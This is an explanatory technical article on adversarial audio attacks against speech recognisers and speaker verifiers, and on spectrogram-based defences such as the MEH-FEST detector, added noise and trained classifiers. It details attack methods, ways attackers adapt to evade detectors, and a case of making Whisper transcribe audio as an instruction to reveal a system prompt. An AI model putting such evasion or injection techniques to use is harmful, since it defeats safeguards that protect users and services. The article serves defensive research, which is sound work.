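# Detecting adversarial audio with spectrograms: simple defences and what they catch

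## How adversarial audio works and what a spectrogram shows

Adversarial audio is a recording that an attacker has altered to make a machine-learning model give the output they want, while a person listening notices little or nothing. The model may be a speech recogniser, which turns speech into text, or a speaker verification system, which decides from a voice whether the speaker is who they claim to be. More recent targets include audio language models, which take sound as input and answer in text or speech.

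The perturbation is the difference between the altered recording and the original. Most attackers use an additive perturbation, a faint second signal added to the recording. A convolutional perturbation instead filters the recording, much as a room adds echo to a voice.

A spectrogram is an image of a sound, with time on one axis, frequency on the other and energy shown as brightness. A perturbation that is invisible in a plot of the waveform can stand out clearly in a spectrogram. Because a computer can produce a spectrogram in a fraction of a second, a defender can inspect audio before the model acts on it, without retraining anything. Checks and transformations applied at this stage are called post-processing defences. Whether they work depends on where the perturbation's energy falls in the spectrogram, which depends on how the attacker found the perturbation.

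### How an attacker finds a perturbation

The attacker picks an ordinary recording and a target output, say a sentence that the speech recogniser should write. The model assigns probabilities to possible outputs, and a loss function turns the probability of the target into a single number that falls as the target becomes more likely. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks*, give the general form of the problem, which in slightly different notation is:

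minimise L(f(x + δ), t) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the recording, δ the perturbation, f the model, t the target and L the loss. The limit ε caps the size of the perturbation, very often measured by its largest sample. An attacker who will accept any wrong output maximises the loss for the correct output instead. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the intended result.

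In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model fully and can compute the gradient of the loss, which shows how much the loss would change if each sample in the recording moved a little. The attacker nudges each sample in the direction that lowers the loss, trims any change that exceeds the cap, and repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) used this method against Mozilla's version of the speech recogniser DeepSpeech. They tried ten wrong phrases on each of 100 recordings and got the exact phrase every time, with perturbations that peaked on average 31 decibels below the recording. A single large step along the gradient, which works on images, did not produce a chosen phrase because the loss fell at first and then levelled off.

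The method also works on a small version of Whisper, an OpenAI speech recogniser newer than DeepSpeech. An undated write-up, *Producing adversarial audio*, uses gradients to make the model transcribe a harmless warning as an instruction to reveal a system prompt.

A black-box attacker can only query a model and see its outputs. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) attacked a small model that recognises single words such as "yes" and "stop", using only its output scores. Their genetic algorithm made many randomly perturbed copies of a clip, then favoured those that scored highest for the target word, mixing and mutating them for up to 500 rounds. The attack succeeded in 87% of attempts, and 23 listeners still gave the clips their original label 89% of the time. A survey, *Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems for Mission-Critical Applications* (2022),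 cautions that this attack may not work well on newer recognisers.

The other black-box method is to build the perturbation on a similar model that the attacker owns and hope it also works on the target. Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021), in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, tried this on speaker identification, where the model picks the speaker from a known list. It worked, but the perturbations had to be ten to a hundred times larger than white-box ones, which gives a defender more to detect.

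### Three senses of "inaudible"

Writers on these attacks use "inaudible" and "imperceptible" for three quite different situations.

Some perturbations go unnoticed because they are too quiet or because a louder sound at nearby frequencies covers them, which is called masking. Some attackers calculate how much noise masking will hide and shape the perturbation to stay under that limit. Carlini and Wagner's perturbations are in this group. They were on average 31 decibels quieter than the original audio, which Carlini and Wagner compare to the difference between the ambient noise of a quiet room and a person talking. These perturbations are in the file at frequencies people can hear, so a spectrogram may show them.

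In another kind of attack, the sound is above the range of human hearing, which ends at about 20 kilohertz. Alzantot and colleagues contrast their own attack with earlier ones that play ultrasound at a microphone. The microphone's output is not exactly proportional to the sound pressure, and this distortion creates a copy of the signal at audible frequencies. A recording with 16,000 samples a second cannot hold any frequency above 8 kilohertz, so a defender examining such a file can find only what the distortion produced, not the ultrasound itself.

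Some perturbations are clearly audible but arouse no suspicion because they resemble hiss, a bad phone line or the echo of a room. Travers and colleagues argue that this is enough for an attacker. They call such audio plausible, and they regard true imperceptibility as impossible to verify because it varies with volume, equipment and the listener's training.

Their listening test gives only partial support for using people to check audio. They hired listeners online, gave them six labelled examples and asked them to rate 30 clips as normal or abnormal. The 119 who passed the controls rated commands hidden inside songs as abnormal 93.7% of the time, so an attacker trying to log in by voice would probably not fool them with a song. But they also rated genuine recordings with background noise as abnormal 46.2% of the time. A bank that relied on such listeners would turn away nearly half of its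 customers who call from noisy places.

### From waveform to spectrogram

Digital audio is a list of numbers, one per sample, usually on a scale from −1 to 1. A waveform plots these numbers against time. It shows when a recording is loud but very little about which frequencies it contains.

The short-time Fourier transform (STFT) supplies the frequencies. It cuts the recording into short overlapping stretches, the frames, and splits each frame into its frequencies:

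X(m, k) = Σ x(n + mH) · w(n) · e^(−2πikn/N), summed over n = 0, 1, …, N − 1

In this formula, x(n) is the nth sample of the recording, m is the frame number and N is the number of samples in each frame. The hop H is the number of samples from the start of one frame to the start of the next. The window w(n) is a set of weights that fades each frame in and out, because an abrupt cut at the edges would spread energy into frequencies that the sound never had. The index k identifies the frequency bins, which are the evenly spaced frequencies at which the transform measures each frame. At a sampling rate of R samples per second, bin k is at kR/N hertz.

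Each X(m, k) is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the strength of that frequency in that frame, and its angle gives the phase, which is where in its cycle the wave starts. A spectrogram drops the phase and usually shows 20·log10|X(m, k)|, the strength in decibels.

Vggvox, one of the models that Travers and colleagues attacked, uses 25-millisecond frames and a 10-millisecond hop. At 16,000 samples a second, the frame length is N = 400 samples and the hop is H = 160. This gives 201 frequency bins, spaced 40 hertz apart from 0 to 8,000 hertz, and 98 frames for one second of sound. Longer frames would give finer frequency bins but blur the timing, so a faint steady tone shows up best with longer frames and a short click with shorter ones.

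Many models do not use these bins directly. People tell low frequencies apart much better than high ones, and the mel scale stretches the frequency axis to match. A common version of it is

mel(f) = 2595 · log10(1 + f/700)

which puts 1,000 hertz at 1,000 mels and 8,000 hertz at about 2,840. The lowest kilohertz therefore takes up 35% of the scale, and the kilohertz from 7,000 to 8,000 hertz takes up less than 5%. Whisper's input, as *Producing adversarial audio* sets out, comes from resampling the audio to 16,000 samples a second, taking the STFT, discarding the phase, pooling the magnitudes into mel bands and taking the logarithm. Older recognisers, DeepSpeech among them, go one step further and apply a cosine transform to each frame, which leaves a short list of numbers, the cepstral features. Pooling by mels suits speech, but it squeezes the top of the spectrum into a few bands, and a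 defender who expects a trace up there has reason to keep the original bins.

### Why a quiet perturbation can be bright

If a speech recording peaks at 0.25 and the perturbation added to it peaks at 0.002, the distortion is 20·log10(0.002/0.25), or about −42 decibels, by Carlini and Wagner's measure, which compares the two peaks. On a waveform plot 400 pixels tall that runs from −1 to 1, each pixel covers 0.005. The speech reaches 50 pixels above and below the centre line, and the perturbation shifts the waveform by less than half a pixel. Carlini and Wagner overlay an original and an adversarial waveform with a much louder perturbation, at −30 decibels, and find them nearly indistinguishable.

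Suppose the perturbation jumps at random between +0.002 and −0.002, which spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies and over the whole clip. The energy in speech is much less even, since a vowel has most of its energy at low frequencies and there is little except room noise between words. All levels in this table are root-mean-square averages, and those for the recording are invented but realistic in size.

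| Part of the spectrogram | Recording alone | Perturbation alone | Perturbation relative to recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vowel, 0–1 kHz | 0.1 | 0.0007 | −43 dB |
| Vowel, 7–8 kHz | 0.0001 | 0.0007 | +17 dB |
| Pause between words, all frequencies | 0.0002 | 0.002 | +20 dB |

The vowel's strong low frequencies hide the perturbation. In the top band and throughout the pause, the perturbation is stronger than the recording itself, so those areas of the spectrogram become visibly brighter. This is partly because the spectrogram uses a logarithmic scale, where every tenfold change in amplitude produces the same 20-decibel change in brightness, however faint the sound. On a linear scale that accommodated the vowel, the pause would look black with or without the perturbation.

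The perturbation leaves a visible trace only where it adds energy that the speech did not already have, so its size alone does not explain the trace. Turning the same recording up by 0.8% also produces a difference that peaks at 0.002, 42 decibels below the recording, but it raises every point in the spectrogram by the same 0.07 decibels, which nobody could see. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* that additive perturbations typically produce broadband high-frequency noise, while their own convolutional ones resemble natural reverberation.

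Some attacks may also favour the quiet regions because of the logarithm in the model's input. The slope of log10(m) is proportional to 1/m, so a given change in a magnitude m alters a logarithmic input far more when m is small. The gradient of the loss includes the same factor, which steers the search towards faint parts of the sound. *Producing adversarial audio* shows this pattern for Whisper, with the optimised changes falling in the non-speech regions and leaving the speech almost unchanged. This single demonstration adjusted spectrogram magnitudes rather than waveform samples, so it does not show where other attacks concentrate their changes. But it suggests that, for a model of this kind, attackers gain most from changing the regions where defenders can most easily see a perturbation.

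### Detecting an attack, removing it and adapting to the defence

A defender who knows where the perturbation lies can try to detect it or remove it. Travers and colleagues discuss an attack that confines its perturbation to the band from 7 to 8 kilohertz, where people hear less well. The defender can monitor that band for unusual power and reject suspicious clips, or filter the band out of every recording. Filtering doesn't reveal that an attack took place, and it changes harmless recordings as well as adversarial ones.

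A detector's false positive rate is the share of ordinary recordings it wrongly flags, and its false negative rate is the share of adversarial recordings it misses. Most detectors give each clip a score and flag those above a threshold, so the defender can move the threshold to lower one rate but must accept an increase in the other. The equal error rate is the value of both rates at the threshold where they are equal. AUC is the area under the curve that plots the detection rate against the false positive rate across all thresholds, so it doesn't depend on choosing one. It equals the probability that the detector scores a random adversarial clip above a random ordinary one, and random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

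These numbers can make a detector look better than it would be in use, because researchers often test on sets with about as many adversarial clips as ordinary ones. Suppose the false positive and false negative rates are both 5% and one clip in 10,000 is adversarial. Out of a million clips, the detector catches 95 of the 100 attacks but also flags 49,995 ordinary clips, so only about one alarm in 527 is real. For a service that handles a lot of audio, the false positive rate matters more than the AUC.

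Defences that try to remove the perturbation are judged instead by how often the attack still succeeds after processing and how much worse the model does on ordinary audio. Early attacks looked weak on the first measure. Carlini and Wagner found that random noise too faint to disturb the transcription of normal recordings broke their basic perturbations.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows the defence as well as the model, and usually builds the defence into the search for a perturbation. Carlini and Wagner made perturbations that survive added noise, but these had to be about 10 decibels louder, or roughly three times the amplitude. Surviving MP3 compression required an increase of about 15 decibels, or between five and six times the amplitude. Even if a determined attacker can beat a removal step such as added noise or compression, that step may still help a detector that runs before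 it, because the attacker has to put more energy into the recording.

An attacker can also adapt to a detector. Travers and colleagues added a second term to the search that penalised changes to the spectrogram. In a white-box attack that cut Vggvox's accuracy to 40%, the penalty halved the change to the spectrogram and increased the waveform perturbation by only a quarter. When they built the perturbation on a substitute model and transferred it, the same penalty made the change to the spectrogram larger, apparently because the two models' internal features did not match.

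## Measuring high-frequency energy in the silent moments of a recording

A faint hiss is easiest to see above 7 kilohertz, in the pauses between words. Zesheng Chen's *On the Detection of Adaptive Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems* (2022) presents MEH-FEST, a detector that checks only this part of the spectrogram. It measures a recording's "minimum energy in high frequencies", which gives the detector its name, and compares that one number with a fixed threshold. Chen tested it against FAKEBOB, an attack on speaker verification, and the detector's success is due in large part to how FAKEBOB searches for a perturbation.

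### FAKEBOB and the hiss it leaves

A speaker verification system compares a recording x with the voice of an enrolled speaker and computes a score S(x). It accepts the recording if the score reaches a threshold θ. Guangke Chen, Sen Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Who is Real Bob?*, designed FAKEBOB for an attacker who can submit recordings and see the score and the decision, and nothing else. The attacker starts from a recording of some other person and minimises

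f(x) = max(θ − S(x), −κ)

where κ is a safety margin. With κ = 0 the search stops as soon as the system accepts.

The attacker does not know θ, so FAKEBOB estimates it first. It starts with the score of a rejected recording as its guess. It then raises the guess by a tenth of that first score, perturbs the recording until its score reaches the guess, and repeats both steps until the system accepts the recording. The accepted recording's score is a slight overestimate of θ.

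The main search needs a gradient, which a black-box attacker cannot compute. FAKEBOB estimates one by adding noise to the recording 50 times and watching the loss:

g = (1/(m·s)) · Σ f(x + s·u_j) · u_j, summed over j = 1, …, m

Each u_j is a burst of random noise as long as the recording, m is 50 and s is 0.001. Half the bursts are negatives of the other half. The attacker wants more of any burst that lowers the loss and less of any that raises it. FAKEBOB then moves every sample by a fixed step against the sign of g, within the cap ε, and repeats.

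Guangke Chen and colleagues attacked two kinds of speaker verification system from Kaldi, an open-source speech toolkit. With the perturbation capped at ε = 0.002 on a scale from −1 to 1, 99% of the attacks succeeded. The attack took 39 iterations on average, or about 1,950 queries, against a GMM system, which describes voices with a mixture of bell curves over cepstral features. It took 84 iterations on average against an i-vector system, which condenses each recording into a short vector. The average perturbation was more than 31 decibels below the recording in power. In a listening test, people reported noise on 20.2% of clips made with this cap and on 10.7% of untouched ones, so the added hiss was not quite imperceptible.

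The result sounds like hiss because the gradient estimate g is a weighted sum of 25 independent bursts of white noise (noise with equal energy at all frequencies), and such a sum is also white noise. A five-second clip at 16,000 samples a second has 80,000 samples, so 25 random directions capture very little of the true gradient. On average, only about 25/80,000 of the energy in g, or 0.03%, lies along the true gradient. That small share is enough to fool the verifier when it accumulates over dozens of iterations. The rest is noise left over from the search, and it spreads over the whole recording, including the pauses.

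Chang, Zesheng Chen and colleagues had already noticed the pattern in an earlier project at Purdue University Fort Wayne, described in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in Speaker Verification Systems* (2021). When they plotted a FAKEBOB perturbation as a mel spectrogram, it was nearly the same colour everywhere.

### One number per recording

MEH-FEST combines three observations. FAKEBOB's perturbation resembles white noise and is present throughout the clip. Speech comes and goes, so the same perturbation matters far more in some frames than in others. And an ordinary recording has little energy at high frequencies, least of all when nobody is speaking. The best place to look is therefore the quietest frame in the top band:

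E = min over m of Σ |X(m, k)|², summed over all bins k from 7,000 hertz upwards

Here X(m, k) is the STFT. Chen used audio with 16,000 samples a second, a window of 400 samples and a hop of 160. He padded each frame with zeros for a 512-point transform, so the bins are 31.25 hertz apart and 33 of them lie between 7,000 and 8,000 hertz.

Taking the minimum saves the defender from finding the pauses. Speech sounds such as "s" and "f" have plenty of energy above 7 kilohertz, so an average over the clip would depend on how many of them the speaker used. They don't affect the minimum as long as the speaker stops for a single 25-millisecond frame.

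Chen computed E for each recording in a trusted set, then set the threshold D to the mean plus three standard deviations, which gave 1.52×10⁻⁴. A clip with E above D counts as adversarial. The defender can set D without adversarial examples or knowledge of the verifier, so the same check can screen audio of this kind for any speaker verification system that accepts it.

### How much noise the threshold allows

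If a pause is otherwise silent and the perturbation is white noise with variance σ², Chen's analysis gives E ≈ 2,057σ² for a five-second clip. A short calculation gives nearly the same figure, assuming a Hann window (the usual smooth fade in and out).

The squared weights of a 400-sample Hann window add up to 150, so the expected energy is 150σ² per bin and 4,950σ² over 33 bins. E is typically lower than this because it is the minimum over about 500 frames, some of which fall well below the average by chance. If the energy in each bin is 150σ² times the square of one standard normal variable, the total over 33 bins is 150σ² times a chi-squared variable with 33 degrees of freedom. That variable averages 33, but the lowest of 500 draws is typically about 13.7, so E is roughly 2,057σ².

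Setting this equal to D gives the faintest noise that the detector should catch:

σ = √(1.52×10⁻⁴ / 2,057) ≈ 2.72×10⁻⁴

FAKEBOB is well above that. If every sample of the perturbation is at one of the limits, +0.002 or −0.002, then σ is 0.002 and E is about 8.2×10⁻³, 54 times the threshold. If the samples are spread evenly between the limits, σ falls to about 0.00115 and E is still 18 times the threshold.

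The chi-squared model makes two simplifications: it counts one random component per bin and treats the bins as independent. Each bin has a real and an imaginary part, so it contributes two components (except the bin at exactly 8,000 hertz). More components mean less variation from frame to frame, and this correction alone would raise the expected minimum to about 2,700σ². But neighbouring bins are correlated, because a faded 400-sample frame contains too little information for them to be independent. With both corrections, the 33 bins behave like a chi-squared variable with about 26 degrees of freedom. The expected minimum is then roughly 1,800σ² to 1,900σ², and the detectable σ rises from 2.72×10⁻⁴ to about 2.9×10⁻⁴. Chen's two simplifications largely cancel, and FAKEBOB exceeds the threshold by so much that the remaining difference has no practical effect on the main result.

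The volume of the recording has a larger effect. E grows with the square of the amplitude, so turning a whole adversarial clip down by about 17 decibels brings a perturbation of σ = 0.002 under the threshold. Many speaker verifiers normalise their cepstral features, so overall volume affects them only weakly. A defender who uses a fixed D should therefore bring every clip to a common speech level before measuring E, or attackers can evade detection by lowering the volume.

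### No false alarms in 120 clips

In 2022 tests on GMM and i-vector systems, MEH-FEST flagged none of 120 ordinary clips and missed one of 1,872 adversarial ones. It took 3.4 milliseconds per clip, so one machine could check a million clips in just under an hour. These are strong results for a detector that consists of a Fourier transform and a comparison, and they leave little room for improvement against FAKEBOB in its original form.

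The test produced no false alarms in 120 clips, but the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, at the usual 95% confidence. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in 120 independent clips is (1 − p)^120, which falls to about 5% at p = 2.5%. A 2.5% rate would mean 25,000 false alarms per million ordinary clips. At that rate, if one clip in 10,000 were adversarial, only about one alarm in 250 would be real, even if the detector caught every attack.

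The true rate may be far lower, but there are two reasons not to assume so. First, the largest E among the 120 clips was 1.51×10⁻⁴, less than 1% below D, so a slightly noisier microphone would have produced a false alarm. Second, the rule of three standard deviations does not by itself ensure a low rate. If E followed a bell curve, the rule would falsely flag 0.135% of ordinary clips, or 1,350 per million. If the shape of the distribution is unknown, the rule guarantees only that the rate is at most 10%. There is little reason to expect a bell curve, because E is a minimum that cannot go below zero and depends on each speaker's equipment.

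Testing more ordinary recordings would settle the question. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below one in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 independent clips without a false alarm. MEH-FEST would process them in under two minutes. The clips would have to come from many speakers and devices, because a tester learns little more about background noise from a hundred clips recorded on the same microphone than from one.

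The estimate for misses is tighter. One miss in 1,872 is 0.05%, and the same kind of calculation gives an upper limit of about 0.25%. These figures apply to FAKEBOB run as its designers intended, by an attacker who doesn't know about MEH-FEST.

### Drowning the perturbation in more noise

Before building its detector, the Fort Wayne group had tried to counter FAKEBOB without detecting it. Guangke Chen and colleagues had found that four defences borrowed from speech recognition, including smoothing the waveform and rounding its samples, had little effect. Chang and colleagues compared denoising the recording, by subtracting an estimate of white noise from its STFT, with adding fresh Gaussian noise to every recording before scoring it.

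Adding noise worked much better than denoising. At σ = 0.002, FAKEBOB succeeded against a GMM system 56% of the time after denoising, but only 5.2% of the time with added noise. The perturbation has to be exactly right to raise the score, so new noise of similar strength disrupts it. The added noise has little effect on the score of an ordinary recording because the speaker's voice is much louder than the noise.

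The table gives the results for added noise. The equal error rate here covers the verifier's own errors, which are wrongly rejecting the enrolled speaker and wrongly accepting others. The numbers 2830 and 61 identify the enrolled speakers.

| System and speaker | Added noise (σ) | Equal error rate | Attack success | Average iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GMM, 2830 | none | 1.12% | 100% | 13.5 |
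| GMM, 2830 | 0.001 | 1.35% | 23.2% | 67.0 |
| GMM, 2830 | 0.002 | 2.58% | 6.8% | 634.9 |
| GMM, 2830 | 0.005 | 5.84% | 6.8% | 701.8 |
| GMM, 61 | none | 0.97% | 100% | 32.5 |
| GMM, 61 | 0.001 | 1.07% | 25.5% | 118.2 |
| GMM, 61 | 0.002 | 1.26% | 3.6% | 575.0 |
| GMM, 61 | 0.005 | 2.04% | 1.4% | 688.1 |
| i-vector, 61 | none | 0.00% | 100% | 76.4 |
| i-vector, 61 | 0.002 | 0.78% | 1.0% | 877.8 |

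At σ = 0.002 the attack on the GMM system also took 25 times as long, because the noise makes each score, and therefore the gradient estimate, unreliable. Its 605 iterations, at 50 queries each, add up to about 30,000 queries for one recording, which a service could easily notice. Chang and colleagues describe the effect on ordinary users as slight, which was true for speaker 61, but for speaker 2830 the equal error rate more than doubled, from about 11 wrong rejections per thousand genuine attempts to 26.

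These success rates describe a single attempt. The added noise differs each time, so an adversarial clip that fails once may pass on a later try. If every clip had a 5.2% chance on each try, an attacker would have a 15% chance of getting in within three tries and a 66% chance within twenty. The defence therefore needs a limit on failed logins.

The version of FAKEBOB that Chang and colleagues ran also handled the noise naively, ending its search the first time the score reached the threshold. Against a noisy system, that first success may be luck and often fails to repeat. An attacker who knew about the noise could demand a higher score before stopping, or average several queries for each estimate.

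A later test suggests that an attacker's knowledge of the defence matters a great deal. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) describes adaptive, gradient-based attacks on the neural speaker verifier ECAPA-TDNN. The attack raised the equal error rate to 69.35% without any defence and to 41.6% with a defence labelled Noise-0.01, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the defence was removed, the same recordings gave an equal error rate of only 2.4%, so the attacker had tailored them to the noise. AudioPure, a more elaborate defence that cleans the audio with a generative model, held the rate to 10.4%. These attacks used gradients from a newer model and are not directly comparable with FAKEBOB's, but they leave little reason to trust added noise alone against an informed attacker.

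### When the attacker knows about MEH-FEST

Zesheng Chen did not stop at the original attack. He also tested two adaptive ones.

The simpler way to evade the detector is to make the perturbation quieter. By the calculation above, a perturbation capped below 2.72×10⁻⁴ stays under the threshold even if every sample is at its limit. This raised the detector's false negative rate to 93%. But a quieter perturbation has less influence on the verifier, and the attack succeeded in only 42% of cases. When Chen combined the detector with added noise, the success rate fell to 7%.

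If the detector misses successful clips as often as unsuccessful ones, about 39% of these attempts both fool the verifier and escape detection. An attacker who can start again with a different recording would need between two and three attempts on average. Added noise lowers the share to about 6.5% and raises the average to about 15 attempts. The two defences complement each other because the detector forces the attacker to keep the perturbation quiet, and the noise then masks it. Noise at σ = 0.002 would be more than seven times as strong as the loudest perturbation that can reliably stay under D. The detector has to run first, because adding the noise before measuring E would put every clip far above the threshold.

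The second adaptation exploits the minimum in the definition of E. The attacker leaves the quietest frames of the recording unperturbed, so E is the energy of an untouched pause, while the perturbation elsewhere can be as loud as before. The detector stopped working once the attacker spared about 20 frames. That is about 4% of the 500 or so frames in a five-second clip, and these are probably the least useful frames to the attacker, because many speaker verifiers discard silent frames before they compute a score.

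Chen also re-chose the threshold D by hand for this attack. A lower D may separate altered clips from ordinary ones while some of the perturbation still reaches the quietest frame. Once the attacker leaves that frame completely alone, the altered clip has essentially the same E as its original, and no value of D can separate them. Hand-tuning also requires the defender to have seen the attack, but a working service has to fix its threshold in advance.

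A defender could replace the minimum with, say, the energy of the frame that is quieter than 90% of the others. The attacker would then have to leave a tenth of the clip unaltered. But in a recording with few pauses, that frame may contain speech, which raises E for ordinary clips and forces a higher threshold. The defender could also look for the dark notch that appears in the spectrogram when a hiss stops for a few frames and then returns. Natural background noise rarely leaves such a notch, but some phones and conferencing programs do because they mute the microphone between words. Either change would need testing on ordinary audio from such devices before anyone relied on it.

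### Rooms, telephones and compressed audio

Chen fed every clip to the system as a file. In many real attacks, the attacker would have to play the sound through a loudspeaker to someone else's microphone. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) treats this as a separate case, which Chen left for later work.

FAKEBOB can still work when played over the air, though Guangke Chen and colleagues raised the cap on the perturbation from 0.002 to 0.05 for playback, making it up to 25 times as strong. With a portable loudspeaker one metre from an iPhone, 76% of attacks on i-vector verification and all of those on GMM verification succeeded. However, the GMM system performed poorly in this setup, as it also rejected 62% of genuine recordings played the same way. In a related task, where the system picks the speaker from an enrolled group or rejects everyone, the attack's success rate against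 the i-vector system fell from 100% at one metre to 70% at two and 10% at eight.

A perturbation that strong should give MEH-FEST more to measure if the loudspeaker and microphone reproduce the band above 7 kilohertz. But room noise can cause false alarms. The threshold D corresponds to white noise about 71 decibels below the file's maximum level, so MEH-FEST wrongly flags an ordinary recording whose background hiss never drops below that. A defender can collect trusted clips in the same room and raise D, but a higher threshold lets stronger perturbations go undetected. If the room contributes noise with σ = 0.002, a FAKEBOB perturbation of equal strength only doubles E, whereas in a silent recording it would multiply E many times over.

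One commercial service seems to have made a similar trade-off. Guangke Chen and colleagues submitted 200 adversarial clips to Microsoft Azure's speaker verification, which returned "error, too noisy" for 190 of them and accepted one of the other ten. The clips flagged as noisy had an average signal-to-noise ratio of 8.8 decibels, against 11.5 for the rest. The researchers suspected that the service checks for noise before verifying the speaker, and they expected this check to reject ordinary customers in noisy places too. When MEH-FEST appeared, hardly anyone had studied how background noise affects detectors of adversarial audio, according to *Leveraging Domain Features for Detecting Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Speech Recognition* (2022).

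Telephone audio causes the opposite error. A conventional phone line carries 8,000 samples a second and therefore nothing above 4 kilohertz. If a bank converts such a call to 16,000 samples a second, the band that MEH-FEST measures stays practically empty, with or without a perturbation, so E is close to zero and every attack passes. Lossy compression can have the same effect, because many codecs save space by discarding faint high frequencies, such as those a perturbation adds to a pause. Chen did not test compressed audio. A service that accepts uploads in several formats would need at least a separate threshold for each, and for some formats no threshold would work.

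### Perturbations with nothing above 7 kilohertz

An attacker could also deliberately remove the trace by filtering everything above 7 kilohertz out of the perturbation after each step of the search. Chen did not try this, but it looks unlikely to weaken the attack much. White noise sampled at 16,000 samples a second has an eighth of its energy between 7 and 8 kilohertz, and most speaker verifiers pool frequencies on the mel scale, giving this band little weight. E would return to its ordinary value. Moving the boundary below 7 kilohertz would catch some of these perturbations, but background noise is usually stronger at lower frequencies, so the detector would lose the near-silence it depends on. Inverted filter banks, a classifier feature with its finest resolution at the top of the spectrum, rely on the same band.

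Other attacks may evade this measurement even if they weren't designed to. FAKEBOB fills the whole spectrum because it estimates gradients from white noise. A white-box attacker computes the real gradient, which can concentrate the perturbation wherever the verifier is most sensitive. Perturbations that imitate reverberation add echoes of the voice, so they add almost nothing to a pause unless speech came just before it. Results on FAKEBOB are therefore weak evidence of whether the measurement would detect either kind of attack.

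*NCCR* (2025) uses MEH-FEST as one of two baselines for a new detector, tested on two neural speaker recognition models with adversarial clips from a toolkit called SpeakerGuard. The other baseline rebuilds each recording from its mel spectrogram with a vocoder, a program that turns the spectrogram back into sound, and measures how much the verification score changes. An ordinary voice should score about the same after rebuilding, while a perturbation that depends on fine detail should lose much of its effect.

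Several newer detectors also disturb the audio and watch the score. *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* compares the scores before and after cleaning the recording, with a threshold set only on ordinary recordings, as in MEH-FEST. It reports good detection with most of the cleaning methods, on clips from a white-box attack whose perturbations did not have to resemble hiss. *MDD* (2025) masks parts of the spectrogram and restores them using a transcript of the speech and a diffusion model, a generative model that rebuilds a signal from noise. It too needs no adversarial examples for training. These methods look for the perturbation's effect on the verifier, so keeping the perturbation below 7 kilohertz does not hide it from them. They need much more computation than one Fourier transform and a comparison, because they run a generative model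 and, where they compare scores, pass the audio through the verifier a second time.

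## Training a classifier on cepstral and spectrogram images

MEH-FEST measures one trace that its designer had already noticed. A defender can instead train a neural network on recordings labelled as ordinary or adversarial. The network may detect traces that nobody has described, including some outside the pauses and the top band. But it needs examples of an attack to learn from, and it will use any difference that separates the two groups of recordings, including differences the attack did not cause.

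### Two sets of attacks and a small network

Samizade, Tan and colleagues (2019) took this approach with speech recognisers in *Adversarial Example Detection by Classification for Deep Speech Recognition*. For a white-box set, they ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on DeepSpeech, using recordings from Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of speech. They picked 100 recordings of 1–2 seconds, 100 of 3–4 seconds and 100 of 6–7 seconds, all more than 68% speech. They attacked each one with three target phrases, ranging in length from "Open all doors" to a request for a restaurant table for sixteen people. This produced 900 adversarial clips, to which they added 900 ordinary recordings that they had not attacked, from the same three length groups.

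For a black-box set, they ran Alzantot's attack on a model that recognises single command words. They took 20 recordings of each of ten words and altered each recording to target each of the other nine words. This gave 1,800 adversarial clips, to which they again added an equal number of ordinary ones. The black-box attack took about 40 seconds per second of audio, and the white-box attack took about four minutes. At that rate, the white-box set required at least 60 hours of computation, which helps explain why both sets are small.

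The two attacks leave perturbations of very different strength. Petersen, Lassen and Schiøler (2019) measured them in *Deep learning based adversarial example detection for speech recognition*, a master's thesis at Aalborg University that used the same clips. In seven of the nine combinations of recording length and target length, the white-box perturbation was on average 25 to 33 decibels weaker than the recording. Forcing the longest phrase into the shortest recordings took far more energy, which reduced the gap to 3.4 decibels. The black-box perturbations were about 10 decibels weaker than the recordings.

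Samizade and colleagues turned each clip into a small image with time on one axis and 40 cepstral coefficients on the other. Their detector is a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights, called kernels, across the image and records how strongly each patch matches each kernel. It has three convolutional layers, with 64, 64 and 32 kernels, then a layer of 128 units that combines the results and an output that labels the clip normal or adversarial. Every kernel is 2×2, so in the first layer it covers two neighbouring frames and two neighbouring coefficients. Samizade and colleagues chose this size because they expected small kernels to respond to small changes.

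That reasoning holds better for time than for frequency. A cepstral coefficient is a weighted sum over all the frequency bands, so a faint change in one band alters nearly every coefficient, and adjacent coefficients don't correspond to adjacent frequencies. Samizade and colleagues didn't compare their kernels with larger ones, so the benefit of the small size is an assumption.

### Known attacks and unfamiliar ones

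They trained on three quarters of each set and tested on the rest, keeping all altered versions of a recording on the same side of the split. The table shows their accuracy, averaged over ten runs, beside that of Petersen and colleagues, who used nearly the same network and the same kind of features. Guessing would score around 50%, because the sets are about half adversarial.

| Trained on | Tested on | Samizade and colleagues | Petersen and colleagues |
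|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | White-box | 99.3% | 99.8% |
| White-box | Black-box | 82.1% | 52.0% |
| Black-box | White-box | 48.8% | 58.2% |
| Black-box | Black-box | 98.4% | 99.7% |
| Both | White-box | 95.5% | 99.8% |
| Both | Black-box | 96.4% | 99.2% |

On attacks of a kind used in training, the network misclassified about three of 450 white-box clips and 14 of 900 black-box clips. When Samizade and colleagues left one length group and its target phrase out of training and tested on that group, accuracy stayed above 99%. The network was therefore not just detecting the sounds of "Open all doors", but the new phrases still came from the same attack on the same recogniser.

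Detecting a type of attack that was absent from the training data was much harder. A network trained on black-box clips did no better than guessing on white-box ones. Samizade and colleagues attribute this to differences between the perturbations, which are faint but have a distinctive pattern in white-box clips, and are stronger and more like everyday noise in black-box clips.

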